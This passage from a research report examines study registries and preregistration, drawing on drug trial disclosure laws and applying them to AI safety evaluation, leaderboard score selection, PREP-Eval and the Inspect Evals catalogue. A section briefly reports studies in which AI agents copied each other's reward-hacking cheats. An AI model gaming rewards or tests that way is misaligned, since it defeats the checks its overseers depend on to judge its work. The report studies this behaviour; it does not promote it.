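Beresford and colleagues recommended software that would show authors similar entries as they registered, and a requirement to explain any repetition. PROSPERO adopted at least the first idea in its 2025 redesign. *Guide to PROSPERO Registration* (Senarathne, 2025), a handbook for staff at a Sri Lankan university, lists a "Similar reviews" section of the form, where authors check for similar records already in PROSPERO. The section comes after the fields for patients, treatments, comparisons and study design.

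No evaluation of the check seems to have appeared by December 2026, but the survey allows a rough estimate of how many duplicates it could prevent. The check is most likely to help people who missed the earlier reviews, who made up 8 of the 18 respondents who had answered "not similar" when registering. If the same share applied to all 85 authors who gave that answer, about 38 of the 138 duplicates (27%) came from teams that had searched and found nothing. A perfect check could have prevented those if every team had then abandoned its review. The true figure could easily be lower, since most respondents who did find similar reviews carried on. It could also be higher if the people who didn't answer the survey were the ones who hadn't searched.

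The check also comes late. In PROSPERO's first-year survey, 81% of respondents had written a full plan before they opened the form. A team that has already written a plan has a reason to decide that its review is "sufficiently different". It would lose less work if it searched and found a duplicate when it had only a question.

Anyone who evaluates the check will also have to decide which reviews really are duplicates. *Development of the systematic review duplication (SRD) tool* (Deng, Wu and Luo, 2026) describes a plan for a standard way to judge this, but the tool is still in development.

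## Publishing failures: how rivals respond

A company that can read about a rival's failed trial may avoid repeating the failure. PROSPERO can't show whether this happens, because it holds plans and not results, but economists have looked for the effect among drug companies after two changes in US law. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies the 2007 Act that ordered companies to publish trial results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) studies the 2017 rule that extended the duty to drugs the FDA has not approved. The papers measure how often companies dropped projects, started new ones or slowed down. Neither counts duplicate trials, so the reader has to judge how much of the work companies didn't do would have been wasteful repetition.

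### Projects dropped after the 2007 law

Hsu and colleagues followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They left out generic drugs, academic trials and phase I trials, the small early safety tests that the law exempted. Most of the remaining projects were in phase II, which uses up to several hundred patients to test whether a drug works, or in phase III. They counted a project as suspended if the company announced that the project had stopped or gave no update for an unusually long time (five years in phases II and III).

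Companies suspended about 5% of projects per year before the law and 14% after it. The rise shrinks by about half, to 4.7 percentage points, when Hsu and colleagues adjust for differences between the two periods, such as older projects and more competitors in the later one.

The financial crisis also began soon after the law passed, and companies drop projects when they run short of money, so Hsu and colleagues compared diseases with each other. They reasoned that academic researchers had been sharing details of their trials since medical journals began requiring registration, so the law would reveal the most new information about diseases where companies ran most of the trials. Suspensions rose more in those diseases, and the difference appeared only after the law. For each 20-point increase in industry's share of the trials, suspensions rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year, or 4.9%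 of the average rate of 11%, and companies started 6.5% fewer phase II and phase III projects.

The two results on suspensions differ greatly in size, although both could be described as a rise of "about 5%". A rise of 4.7 percentage points nearly doubles the rate from before the law, while a rise of 4.9% barely changes it. The larger rise comes from the simple before-and-after comparison, which is easier to distort.

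Another weakness of the comparison between diseases is its assumption that academic trials were already fairly open by 2007. The journals' rule covered registration but not results. Cunningham and colleagues found that even among non-industry phase II trials that finished between 2010 and 2016, only about 20% had reported results within two years. If academics were sharing so little, some other feature of the diseases that companies dominate may explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues' result held up when they tested several candidates, including access to finance and companies' capacity to innovate.

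### What companies learned from each other

A rival's failure gives a company a reason to continue, because it will face less competition, and a reason to stop, because its own drug may fail in the same way. According to Hsu and colleagues, companies before the law could find out which rival projects existed and when they ended, but knew little about how the trials worked or their results. Before the law, a company became less likely to suspend a project after rivals had suspended theirs for the same disease at the same stage, whereas after the law it became more likely to suspend it.

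Companies with weaker recent records accounted for most of this change, and failures at stronger companies had the most influence. Companies that were short of money also cut more projects. Companies did not generally respond to rivals' successes.

A registry that listed only which studies exist would give researchers roughly the information drug companies had before 2007. On this evidence, that isn't enough to make people drop work that is likely to fail, and it may even encourage them to carry on. They also need to know how the earlier attempt failed.

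This explanation has a gap, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the 2007 law exempted drugs that never won approval, which include most drugs that fail in trials. Companies may have learned from the trial designs in the new registry entries, or from failures that rivals published voluntarily. The analysis can't distinguish these possibilities because it counts rivals' suspended projects, not the reports a company could have read about them.

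A suspension also doesn't prove that a company avoided waste, since the drug might have worked. Some evidence suggests that companies chose well. After the law, their investment more closely followed the stock market's valuation of their opportunities. Drugs whose development began after the law also had about 49% fewer reports of serious side effects each year. But the data on side effects end in 2017, so the newer group includes only drugs that reached approval within a decade, and those may be unusual.

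Hsu and colleagues also calculate that the slower growth in drug projects may have led to the loss of 7.6 million years of healthy life. This figure is very uncertain because it comes from comparing groups of diseases among the 20 leading causes of ill health at only two dates, 2000 and 2016, and many other things affected those diseases in between. Hsu and colleagues reach no conclusion on whether the public gained or lost overall.

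### Slower trials after 2017

Cunningham and colleagues looked mainly at trials that companies ran between 2010 and 2019. After the new rule, companies published more of their results but took longer to produce them.

| Company trials | Before the 2017 rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful phase II trials reported within two years of finishing | 60% | 75% |
| Successful phase II trials reported within two years of finishing | 85% | 92% |
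| Median length of a phase II trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase II trials finished within a year of starting | 20–25% | about 15% |
| Phase I trials with a follow-on trial within a year | nearly 70% | under 50% |
| Sites taking part in a phase II cancer trial after two years | about 8 | under 4 |

The rule almost certainly caused the rise in reporting. During the first year after a trial ended, companies reported at much the same pace as they had before the rule. Reporting rose at the one-year deadline, when companies released many unsuccessful results at once.

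It is harder to show that the rule caused the slowdown, because trials may have become slower or more expensive for other reasons. Trials that started in 2015 and 2016 were already somewhat slower, which could mean that the trend began before the rule or that companies were already responding to it. They had known since 2014 that it was coming, and if a typical trial took 700 days, one that started after February 2015 would usually finish after January 18, 2017, and so fall under the rule. The pandemic doesn't explain the slowdown, which remains when data from after March 2020 are excluded.

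The best evidence for this explanation comes from universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The share of their trials reported within two years rose from about 20% to about 60%, a much larger increase than among companies, but their trials slowed far less, if at all. So the paperwork probably didn't cause the companies' delays.

Company trials also slowed more when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, which is when a company has the most to learn by waiting. Among cancer trials after 2017, doubling the number of pending results was associated with about a 0.35 percentage point lower monthly chance of finishing, compared with an average of 1.8%. There was no such link before 2017.

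Companies may also have gone slowly to keep their results from rivals for longer, since the reporting deadline runs from the end of the trial. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data don't fully separate it from waiting to learn. A registry could weaken this motive by counting the deadline from the originally planned end date, though teams might respond by planning longer studies.

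Companies' reactions also depended on how a rival's drug resembled their own. They started fewer phase II trials when drugs that act on the body in the same way failed in phase II, but more when drugs for the same broad class of disease failed, presumably because they expected less competition. The estimates aren't very stable, and some change sign with further controls. They are also in some tension with Hsu and colleagues' finding that, after 2007, failures in the same disease led companies to stop. Perhaps the narrower groups in that study, which matched both the disease and the stage of the trial, contained more drugs that worked in the same way.

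If the pattern is real, a registry should let people search by method as well as by problem. When one technique for detecting deception in AI models fails, researchers have a reason not to repeat it, but they may also have a good reason to try a different one.

### Which companies start fewer trials

Menghan Wang (2024) found that under compulsory disclosure, sponsors with a higher risk of losing an information advantage were less inclined to start new trials. Wang treats this as a trade-off between the public benefit of shared knowledge and the disadvantage to those who have to share it.

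This fits the declines in the other two studies, but it doesn't follow that disclosure reduces the total number of trials. Hsu and colleagues count new projects only in diseases where a company had been active in the previous three years, so they could miss newcomers. Cunningham and colleagues measure how soon a company starts the next trial of a drug that has been through phase I. If published results help outsiders enter a field but give the leaders less reason to hurry, the total number of trials could hold steady or rise while established companies start fewer and run them more slowly.

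This is only a possibility, and the figures from Hsu's and Cunningham's teams can't confirm it because they use different measures and cover different changes in the law. A direct test would count the trials that newcomers and established companies started before and after a single rule took effect.

### When waiting pays

Cunningham and colleagues explain the slowdown with a model of two companies and two periods. Each company can run its trial in the first period or wait until the second, when it may have seen the other's result. With a certain probability, which the authors call the correlation, the two trials must have the same outcome. Otherwise, their outcomes are independent.

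Suppose a trial costs 2, succeeds with probability 0.3 and earns a prize of 10 if it succeeds. The correlation is 0.8. Anything that happens in the second period is worth only 0.8 times as much as it would be in the first. The market has room for both drugs, and the rival is already running its trial. If the second company acts now, it can expect:

0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1

If the second company waits and sees the rival succeed, its chance of success rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and its trial is worth 8.6 − 2 = 6.6. If it sees the rival fail, its chance falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The trial would then lose 1.4 on average, so the company doesn't run it. Since the rival succeeds 30% of the time, the company expects to gain 0.3 × 6.6 = 1.98 if it can see the result. If the rival keeps the result secret, the company runs its trial and expects to gain 1, as before.

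Let a be the chance that the rival discloses its result. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1.98a + 1 × (1 − a)) = 0.8(1 + 0.98a)

This is more than 1 once a exceeds about 0.26. If disclosure is certain, waiting is worth 1.58.

Disclosure does prevent waste in this example. In the 70% of cases where the rival fails, the second company avoids spending 2 on a trial that would probably fail too. It gives up a working drug in only about 4% of all cases (0.7 × 0.06). The larger drawback is that when the rival succeeds, patients wait another period for the second drug.

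A worse delay is possible when neither company has started, because each would like the other to go first. In one solution to the model, each company chooses at random whether to start, with odds such that neither would gain by changing its strategy. With the same numbers and certain disclosure, each company has about a 26% chance of starting in the first period, so there is a 55% chance that neither does. If the chance of disclosure is only 50%, the chance that neither starts falls to 24%.

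Whether full disclosure is worth this delay depends on how much the public gains from each success. Suppose one company goes first and the other waits. If each success is worth 2 to the public, on top of the company's prize, the total value is 3.6 with full disclosure and 3.2 with none. If each success is worth 10 to the public, the totals are 7.6 and 8.0, so secrecy does better. The totals are equal when each success is worth about 6.2 to the public.

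The example also assumes that a success earns the prize only once, as the authors do when they calculate the effect on the public. Elsewhere in their proofs, a company that succeeds in the first period earns the prize again in the second. Under that assumption, acting now is worth 3.4, and waiting can't match it even if disclosure is certain. So disclosure causes this kind of delay only when a head start is worth fairly little.

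Competition can delay drug development even if one trial's results don't help predict the other's. If the market is too small for two drugs, a company may wait until it knows its rival has failed, and disclosure lets it find out sooner.

### How much of this applies to AI safety research

Whether a team should wait for a rival's result depends heavily on the cost of the experiment. If the trial in the example cost 0.5 instead of 2, it would be worth running even after the rival had failed, because a 6% chance of winning 10 is worth 0.6. The rival's result could never change the decision, so there would be no reason to wait for it. If the rival is certain to disclose its result and the other numbers stay the same, waiting is worthwhile only if the trial costs more than about 1.2. A team that can run a standard set of test questions in an afternoon should therefore run it without waiting. A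 year-long alignment project, or a study that compares how far novices get with and without a model, is more like a drug trial, where waiting can be worthwhile.

The two experiments must also be similar enough for one's result to predict the other's. In the example, waiting for a result that is certain to appear is worthwhile only if the correlation is above about 0.45. The correlation may be lower between teams that use different methods on the same alignment problem, in which case publishing one team's failure wouldn't slow the other down much.

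Many safety experiments take weeks instead of years, so a rival's results may be only a month away. A team then loses very little by waiting, and even a small chance of learning something useful justifies the wait. But with a reporting deadline of a year, as in US drug law, waiting would often be pointless because developers may have replaced the model by then. If a result lost 60% of its value during the wait, waiting would be worth at most 0.4 × 1.98 = 0.79, and the team would do better to act now. A short deadline makes a registry more useful to people choosing a project, but it also makes them more likely to wait.

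The second company in the model does nothing while it waits, whereas a safety team would normally work on something else. This is probably the most important difference from the model. If the other project is equally valuable, the field loses little from the change of order. Alignment has plenty of open questions, so a registry that led a team to postpone one of them could improve the division of labour without reducing the amount of research. The drug studies measure delays to particular projects but don't show what the scientists did in the meantime.

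Some work is urgent, though. A developer that plans to release an AI model next month needs to know now whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The public gets most of the benefit of finding out in time, and in the theoretical model, full disclosure is most likely to do harm when the public has a lot to gain from early success. But evaluations differ from drug trials, because a developer can use a reliable finding that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, whereas a failed drug earns nothing.

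Safety results are also partly a public good, because people can use them without helping to pay for them. In the drug model, the second company still has to run its own trial to win the prize. An AI company could often copy a published training method almost for free. If disclosure were certain and copying gave the company the full benefit, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4, compared with 1.58 in the original example. Companies that care only about their own costs would then have an even stronger reason to let someone else go first.

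But people who mainly want the problem solved have a reason to start early, because they value the benefit to others. Academics who want credit for a discovery also have a reason to hurry. Non-commercial drug sponsors, which disclosed far more after 2017 without slowing down much, are probably a better guide to how universities and non-profits would behave. For AI developers, the pharmaceutical companies are a better guide, at least for expensive research whose results competitors could use.

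## Registering a study's plan before its results are known

A team can publish its results and still mislead readers by choosing which ones to report. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. If each outcome has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one will is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Readers who see only the successful outcome will think the risk of a false result was 5%. They would be right if the team had registered that outcome in advance as the primary one.

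Registration also reveals studies whose results were never reported. Suppose 20 teams test a useless method of training AI models to be honest, and only the one that gets a good result by chance publishes. A registry would list the other 19 studies without results, which would give readers a good reason to distrust the published success. Readers would still have to ask the 19 teams what happened.

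### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

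Kaplan and Irvin think registration may explain much of the drop, because it stopped researchers from choosing their best outcome after seeing the results. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those researchers had been able to report that measure as their main result, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, not far from the earlier rate.

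They also checked other explanations. The share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo was 60% in the earlier period and 64% in the later one, so the later trials didn't use tougher comparisons. Nearly all trials of this size get published, so there can be little publication bias.

The choice of outcome seems to explain little of the fall in positive results. Earlier trials often measured blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than the number of deaths. But the fall also appears among those of the 55 trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes. Roughly 7 of 14 of these found a benefit before 2000, and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

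Still, the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones weren't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, which may mean researchers had fewer effective drugs to test. Patients in the control groups were probably also getting better routine care, which would leave less for a new drug to improve. 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Registration may have contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but probably didn't cause all of it.

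### How often researchers keep to the plan

Registration lets readers see when researchers have changed an outcome, but it doesn't prevent the change. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 studies of such changes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a mismatch between the registered and published primary outcomes. The reviewers didn't calculate a pooled rate because the studies' methods differed so much, and they rated the overall risk of bias as moderate to high.

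Two individual studies found similar rates. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found at least one change in 130 of 389 trials (33.4%). *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (26.7%) in journals on digestive and liver disease.

Some of these changes are more suspicious than others. In 32 of the 76 digestive and liver trials, the researchers measured the outcome at a different time from the one they had registered, which may have an innocent explanation, such as slow recruitment. In another 13, they promoted a secondary outcome to primary, as one would expect if the secondary outcome had turned out better.

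These percentages also leave out trials that never had a usable plan. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* started with 559 published trials. Of these, 4 had no registration, 92 had one filed only after the study was complete, and another 74 had one that described the primary outcome unclearly or not at all. That left 389 trials that could be compared. Only 259 of the 559 (46%) had a clear primary outcome that was registered in time and reported without changes.

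This is a poor record given the journals' rule on registration. Editors and reviewers could have compared each article with its registry entry, and evidently many didn't. An AI registry would also need someone to make that comparison, or it would mostly help the few readers who check for themselves.

### What changed when registration became law

Two studies compare trials from before and after the 2007 US law that made registration compulsory. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers high-risk heart devices.

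| | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Non-positive drug trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive drug trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |
| Device trials registered | 24 of 48 | 115 of 117 |
| Device trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov | 7 of 48 | 98 of 117 |
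| Device trials published in a journal | 28 of 48 | 100 of 117 |

The increases in registration and results are large. The improvement in publication bias among the drug trials is less certain, because only six trials after the law were non-positive. If non-positive trials had kept going unpublished at the old rate of 10 in 29, there would still have been about an 8% chance of all six being published. The journals' own rule probably also contributed to the changes.

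Both studies also cover only FDA-approved products. Companies seeking approval have to deal with the regulator anyway, and they posted results for 32 of the 41 later drug trials within 30 days of approval. Trials of products that failed are a harder test, since their sponsors have less to gain from reporting. The FDA's 2026 analysis, which wasn't limited to approved products, found that a larger share of trials had no posted results.

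Researchers report much less when no law applies to them. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results on the site. Only four of the 1,468 trials with missing results were subject to the US reporting law. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals or on other registries, so the figure may overstate how much went unreported. But most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov are not covered by that law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A voluntary AI registry would probably collect plans faster than results.

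### Accepting a study before its results

Some journals accept studies before the results are known, which removes the motive for hiding a disappointing result. In this format, called a registered report, researchers send the journal their plan and run the experiment only after the editors have provisionally accepted it. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* notes that parapsychologists had tried a similar remedy for publication bias much earlier.

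A registered report goes further than an ordinary registry entry because the journal accepts the paper before the results are known, so the team gains little by searching for a better outcome. A team with only a registry entry can still abandon the write-up because it expects journals to reject a null result.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites work by Scheel and colleagues (2021), among others, that found smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies than in other studies. We would expect this if preregistration reduces bias. But researchers might also preregister ideas they already doubt, which would produce more null results even if preregistration didn't change how anyone conducted their research.

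Registered reports suit slow fields better than fast ones. If reviewers take three months to approve a plan, the AI model the team wanted to test may already be out of date. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes the workshops as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences, and says that AI research venues don't require preregistration.

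### What an AI evaluator can choose afterwards

While repeating a drug trial is expensive, AI researchers can often rerun an experiment until they get the result they want, because another run may take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro lists the choices that a researcher can vary between runs, including the model version, the prompt wording, the settings that control randomness, the number of retries, and what to do when the model refuses to answer.

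Vaccaro tested how much these choices matter by simulating a study of anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question, handling of outliers and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a sign that the finding was robust.

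The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model seems dangerous. A model with a 2% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

The choice of scoring method can also change a study's results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On questions about sycophancy, models scored 19.6 percentage points better on the open-ended version, but the two versions also used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't mean that the models became safer. In a separate check, Gringras found that identifying refusals with a simple keyword search instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

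Medical researchers are usually tempted to make a treatment look effective, but in AI safety the temptation depends on who is testing. A team with a new alignment method wants a high score, while a developer testing its own model for dangerous capabilities may want a low one so that it can release the model. A search for suspiciously high scores would miss the second bias. A registered plan guards against both if it fixes the number of attempts and the scoring.

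### The leaderboard with hidden entries

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

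Choosing the best of many scores raises the published score even if every version of the model is equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, and four other models ranked between those two scores. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

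The identical entries had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, a company that entered 27 identical models and published the highest score would gain about 20 points on average from luck alone. Real versions differ, so the gain could be larger. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

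Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that users saw Cohere's models less often than others. That gives them a motive to criticize the site, but the result of the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on it.

A company has good reasons to test 27 versions and release the best one, but the score used to choose that version is not a reliable estimate of how good it is. One solution is to test the chosen version again with new votes. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to let each company test only a few versions at once, perhaps three. If each version had a numbered public entry before the voting began, readers would at least know that the published score was the best of 27.

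### The PREP-Eval protocol

Developers may make similar choices without disclosing them in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers had chosen the tests they reported, or whether they had run others. Outsiders therefore have no way to find out whether the developers left out bad results.

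*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for planning, registering and reporting an AI evaluation. For example, a university team could use it to test how well a new model can find security flaws in software.

1. **Goals.** The team writes down what the evaluation is for and what would count as success, such as estimating the share of 400 planted flaws that the model finds to within 5 percentage points. It also lists its resources and what could go wrong.
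2. **Design.** The team compares existing tests, justifies its choice or builds a new one, and decides how it will analyse the results.
3. **Plan and registration.** The team drafts a timetable, asks others to review the plan, and submits the final version to a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** The team runs a pilot, fixes any problems and records the changes. It then runs the full test and cleans the data.
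5. **Analysis.** The team looks through the data for unexpected patterns, adjusts the analysis if necessary, carries out the planned analysis and checks the assumptions behind it.
6. **Review.** The team draws conclusions, notes what it would do differently and decides what to do next. Finally, it completes the registration with a report that explains every departure from the plan.

PREP-Eval lets the team change its plan after the pilot, and again after a first look at the full data. The later change is riskier, because by then the team may know which analysis gives the result it wants. The protocol relies on the team to disclose such changes. A stricter version could let the team explore a fifth of the data and then commit to an analysis for the rest.

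PREP-Eval also leaves open which repository to use. If teams uploaded their plans to different sites, each plan would have a date, but nobody could search them all at once to check whether another team had already started the same evaluation. The record of medical trials also suggests that some teams would never complete the final report unless a funder, journal or regulator insisted on it.

Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six examples, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce falsehoods and a choice between two face recognition systems. They expect it to be most useful to small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations. They don't report whether the protocol changes what those teams find.

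### Registering for the next model

A registration date is weaker evidence in AI research than in medicine that a plan was made before the results were known. A medical researcher who registers a trial before enrolling the first patient can't already know the result, but an AI researcher can run an entire study on a public model, find the prompt that gives the desired answer, register that prompt and run the study again.

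Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Researchers develop their method on current models and register it along with a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the registered study on the first qualifying model to come out. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might specify the model families, a minimum benchmark score, a maximum price, and what happens if the new model often gives unusable answers.

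Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. They assumed people had written all of them, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged whether the person had eaten fewer calories on the first day or the second. The second day was the correct answer for about half the pairs. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as producing a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

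When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it usually failed to do so on the next. This happened in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six failed to produce one on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 97%.

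The 53% threshold in the diary results is easy to reach by chance. A model choosing at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so about 69% of the false findings would disappear on the next model by chance alone. Their disappearance still supports the method, because it means that tuning a prompt on the current model gives little advantage on the next one. But 12 of the 44 false findings (27%) did recur, far more than the 5% that a conventional test allows. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a conventional test would require 59%. Only two of their diary results reached that level, and neither did so again on the next model.

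The protection was somewhat weaker against a more cunning researcher who registered the combination that had worked best so far, but the next model still blocked at least 60% of false findings. When all the eligible models came from one company, it blocked at least half. The method detected real differences in calories about as often as repeating the study on the same model did. The wait for the next qualifying model was short, averaging 14.5 days.

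This approach suits claims about AI models in general, such as the claim that flattery makes them less truthful. A developer can't use it to decide whether a particular model is safe to release next week. It could also lead researchers to reject a finding that was true of the old model, because models differ. For example, Gringras found that one way of splitting tasks among several copies of a model made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, on the same questions.

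### Who preregisters AI studies

Few AI researchers seem to preregister their studies. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 635 benchmarks in a common format that includes a field for a link to a preregistration. That field was empty for all 635.

That count doesn't show that nobody preregistered, because Reuel and colleagues didn't search for preregistrations. Most of the other fields were also empty, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation. The records also describe benchmarks, whereas researchers usually preregister studies that use benchmarks. Gringras, for instance, registered a study that used existing benchmarks. But Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, so the true rate is probably low.

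Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that direct how a model works through a task. Gringras registered in advance that a difference of less than 2 percentage points would count as no meaningful change. Two of the scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, and the third lowered it by 7.3. With 60,112 scored answers, even the 0.8-point differences were statistically significant. Without the registered limit, a writer could have decided after seeing the results whether to call those differences harmful or trivial.

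Gringras discovered that the questions registered to test sycophancy actually tested factual recall, registered an addendum with new questions, and reported the results for both sets. Readers can see what changed and decide whether the explanation is convincing.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the number of agents, the main outcome, the analysis code and a predicted range for the result in a protocol saved to the project's repository. Vaid also says that the analysis combining the experiments came later, so readers know to treat it with more caution.

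Outsiders can't check any of this yet, because Vaid will release the protocols only with the published article. A hash commitment, a short code that can later prove a document existed and hasn't changed, could have established the dates without revealing the plans.

Because the plans were private, they also couldn't help other teams avoid duplication. Vaid cites three other 2026 studies of how cheating spreads between agents, two of which came out only a month or two earlier. If all four teams had registered publicly, they might have divided the work. But the overlap was also useful. Another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, while in Vaid's experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and the OpenAI models often did. Readers who saw only one of these studies might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which company's models were more honest.

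### Work that is hard to plan

Much AI safety research is exploratory. A researcher looks inside a model without knowing what they will find, or talks to it for a week and notices something odd. A detailed plan would be useless for such work, and requiring one might discourage it.

Vaccaro recommends that researchers explore freely, say that they did, and then preregister a separate study to confirm anything important. A forum post, *pre registering a study*, follows this pattern. After exploratory work on whether a language model gives more false answers once it has already given some, the post registers two hypotheses for a follow-up. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the plan should be short and contain only what readers need to tell a planned analysis from an unplanned one.

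Plans can also allow for surprises. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers register that if a model gets less than 20% of the pilot questions right, they will give it more context, and if it gets more than 90% right, they will switch to harder questions. They can then adapt the test without deciding, after seeing the main results, which version to count.

Another objection is that AI experiments are too cheap to need plans. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues (2023), who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a flattering result, and that readers can't see discarded versions in the final code. Both sides have a point. A sceptic can run a one-dollar experiment with 100 different prompts, which tests the result better than a preregistered plan does, but few people will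 bother. Preregistration is most valuable for studies that nobody can repeat cheaply, such as one that compares how well hundreds of novices perform with and without a model.

A plan also doesn't guarantee good methods. According to *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, some participants overfitted their models, tuning them too closely to the available data, even after researchers had explained preregistration and guided them through it.

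In tests for dangerous capabilities, a registered plan is more useful when testers fail to find a capability than when they find one. If they find a prompt that gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the attack works whether or not they planned to try that prompt. A registered plan would add little, and a rule against unplanned attempts would make the test worse. But if they report that the model can't write one, readers need to know how hard they tried. The team could register a minimum effort in advance, such as 200 hours of expert work and 100 attempts per task, and remain free to try anything else.

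## Existing catalogues and results repositories for AI evaluations

In 2026, people who evaluate AI models can look up whether a test already exists, and often whether anyone has published a particular model's score on it. But no public registry seems to show which evaluations people are planning or running.

### Inspect Evals, a catalogue of tests

Inspect is free software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for running evaluations. Inspect Evals is a catalogue of tests for it, which AISI started in May 2024 with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, lists METR, the think tank RAND and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the catalogue's users.

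A catalogue saves teams from writing the same test twice. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) write in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up one benchmark for AI agents could take a person a week, and that their shared software cut this to hours. If ten teams need the same test and share one version, they could save about nine weeks of work in total.

Inspect Evals used to hold the code for all its evaluations in a single package. Contributors submitted evaluations, and the maintainers reviewed each one thoroughly before adding it. By May 2026 the package contained more than 120 evaluations, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons why this approach could not continue. The evaluations relied on different versions of the same supporting software, so pinning versions to keep one evaluation's results stable could break another. The thorough reviews also made submitting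 an evaluation slow and laborious.

Since May 8, 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' own repositories. The author submits a short file with the test's title, a description and a link to the exact version of the code, so everyone who follows the link runs the same test even if the author later changes it.

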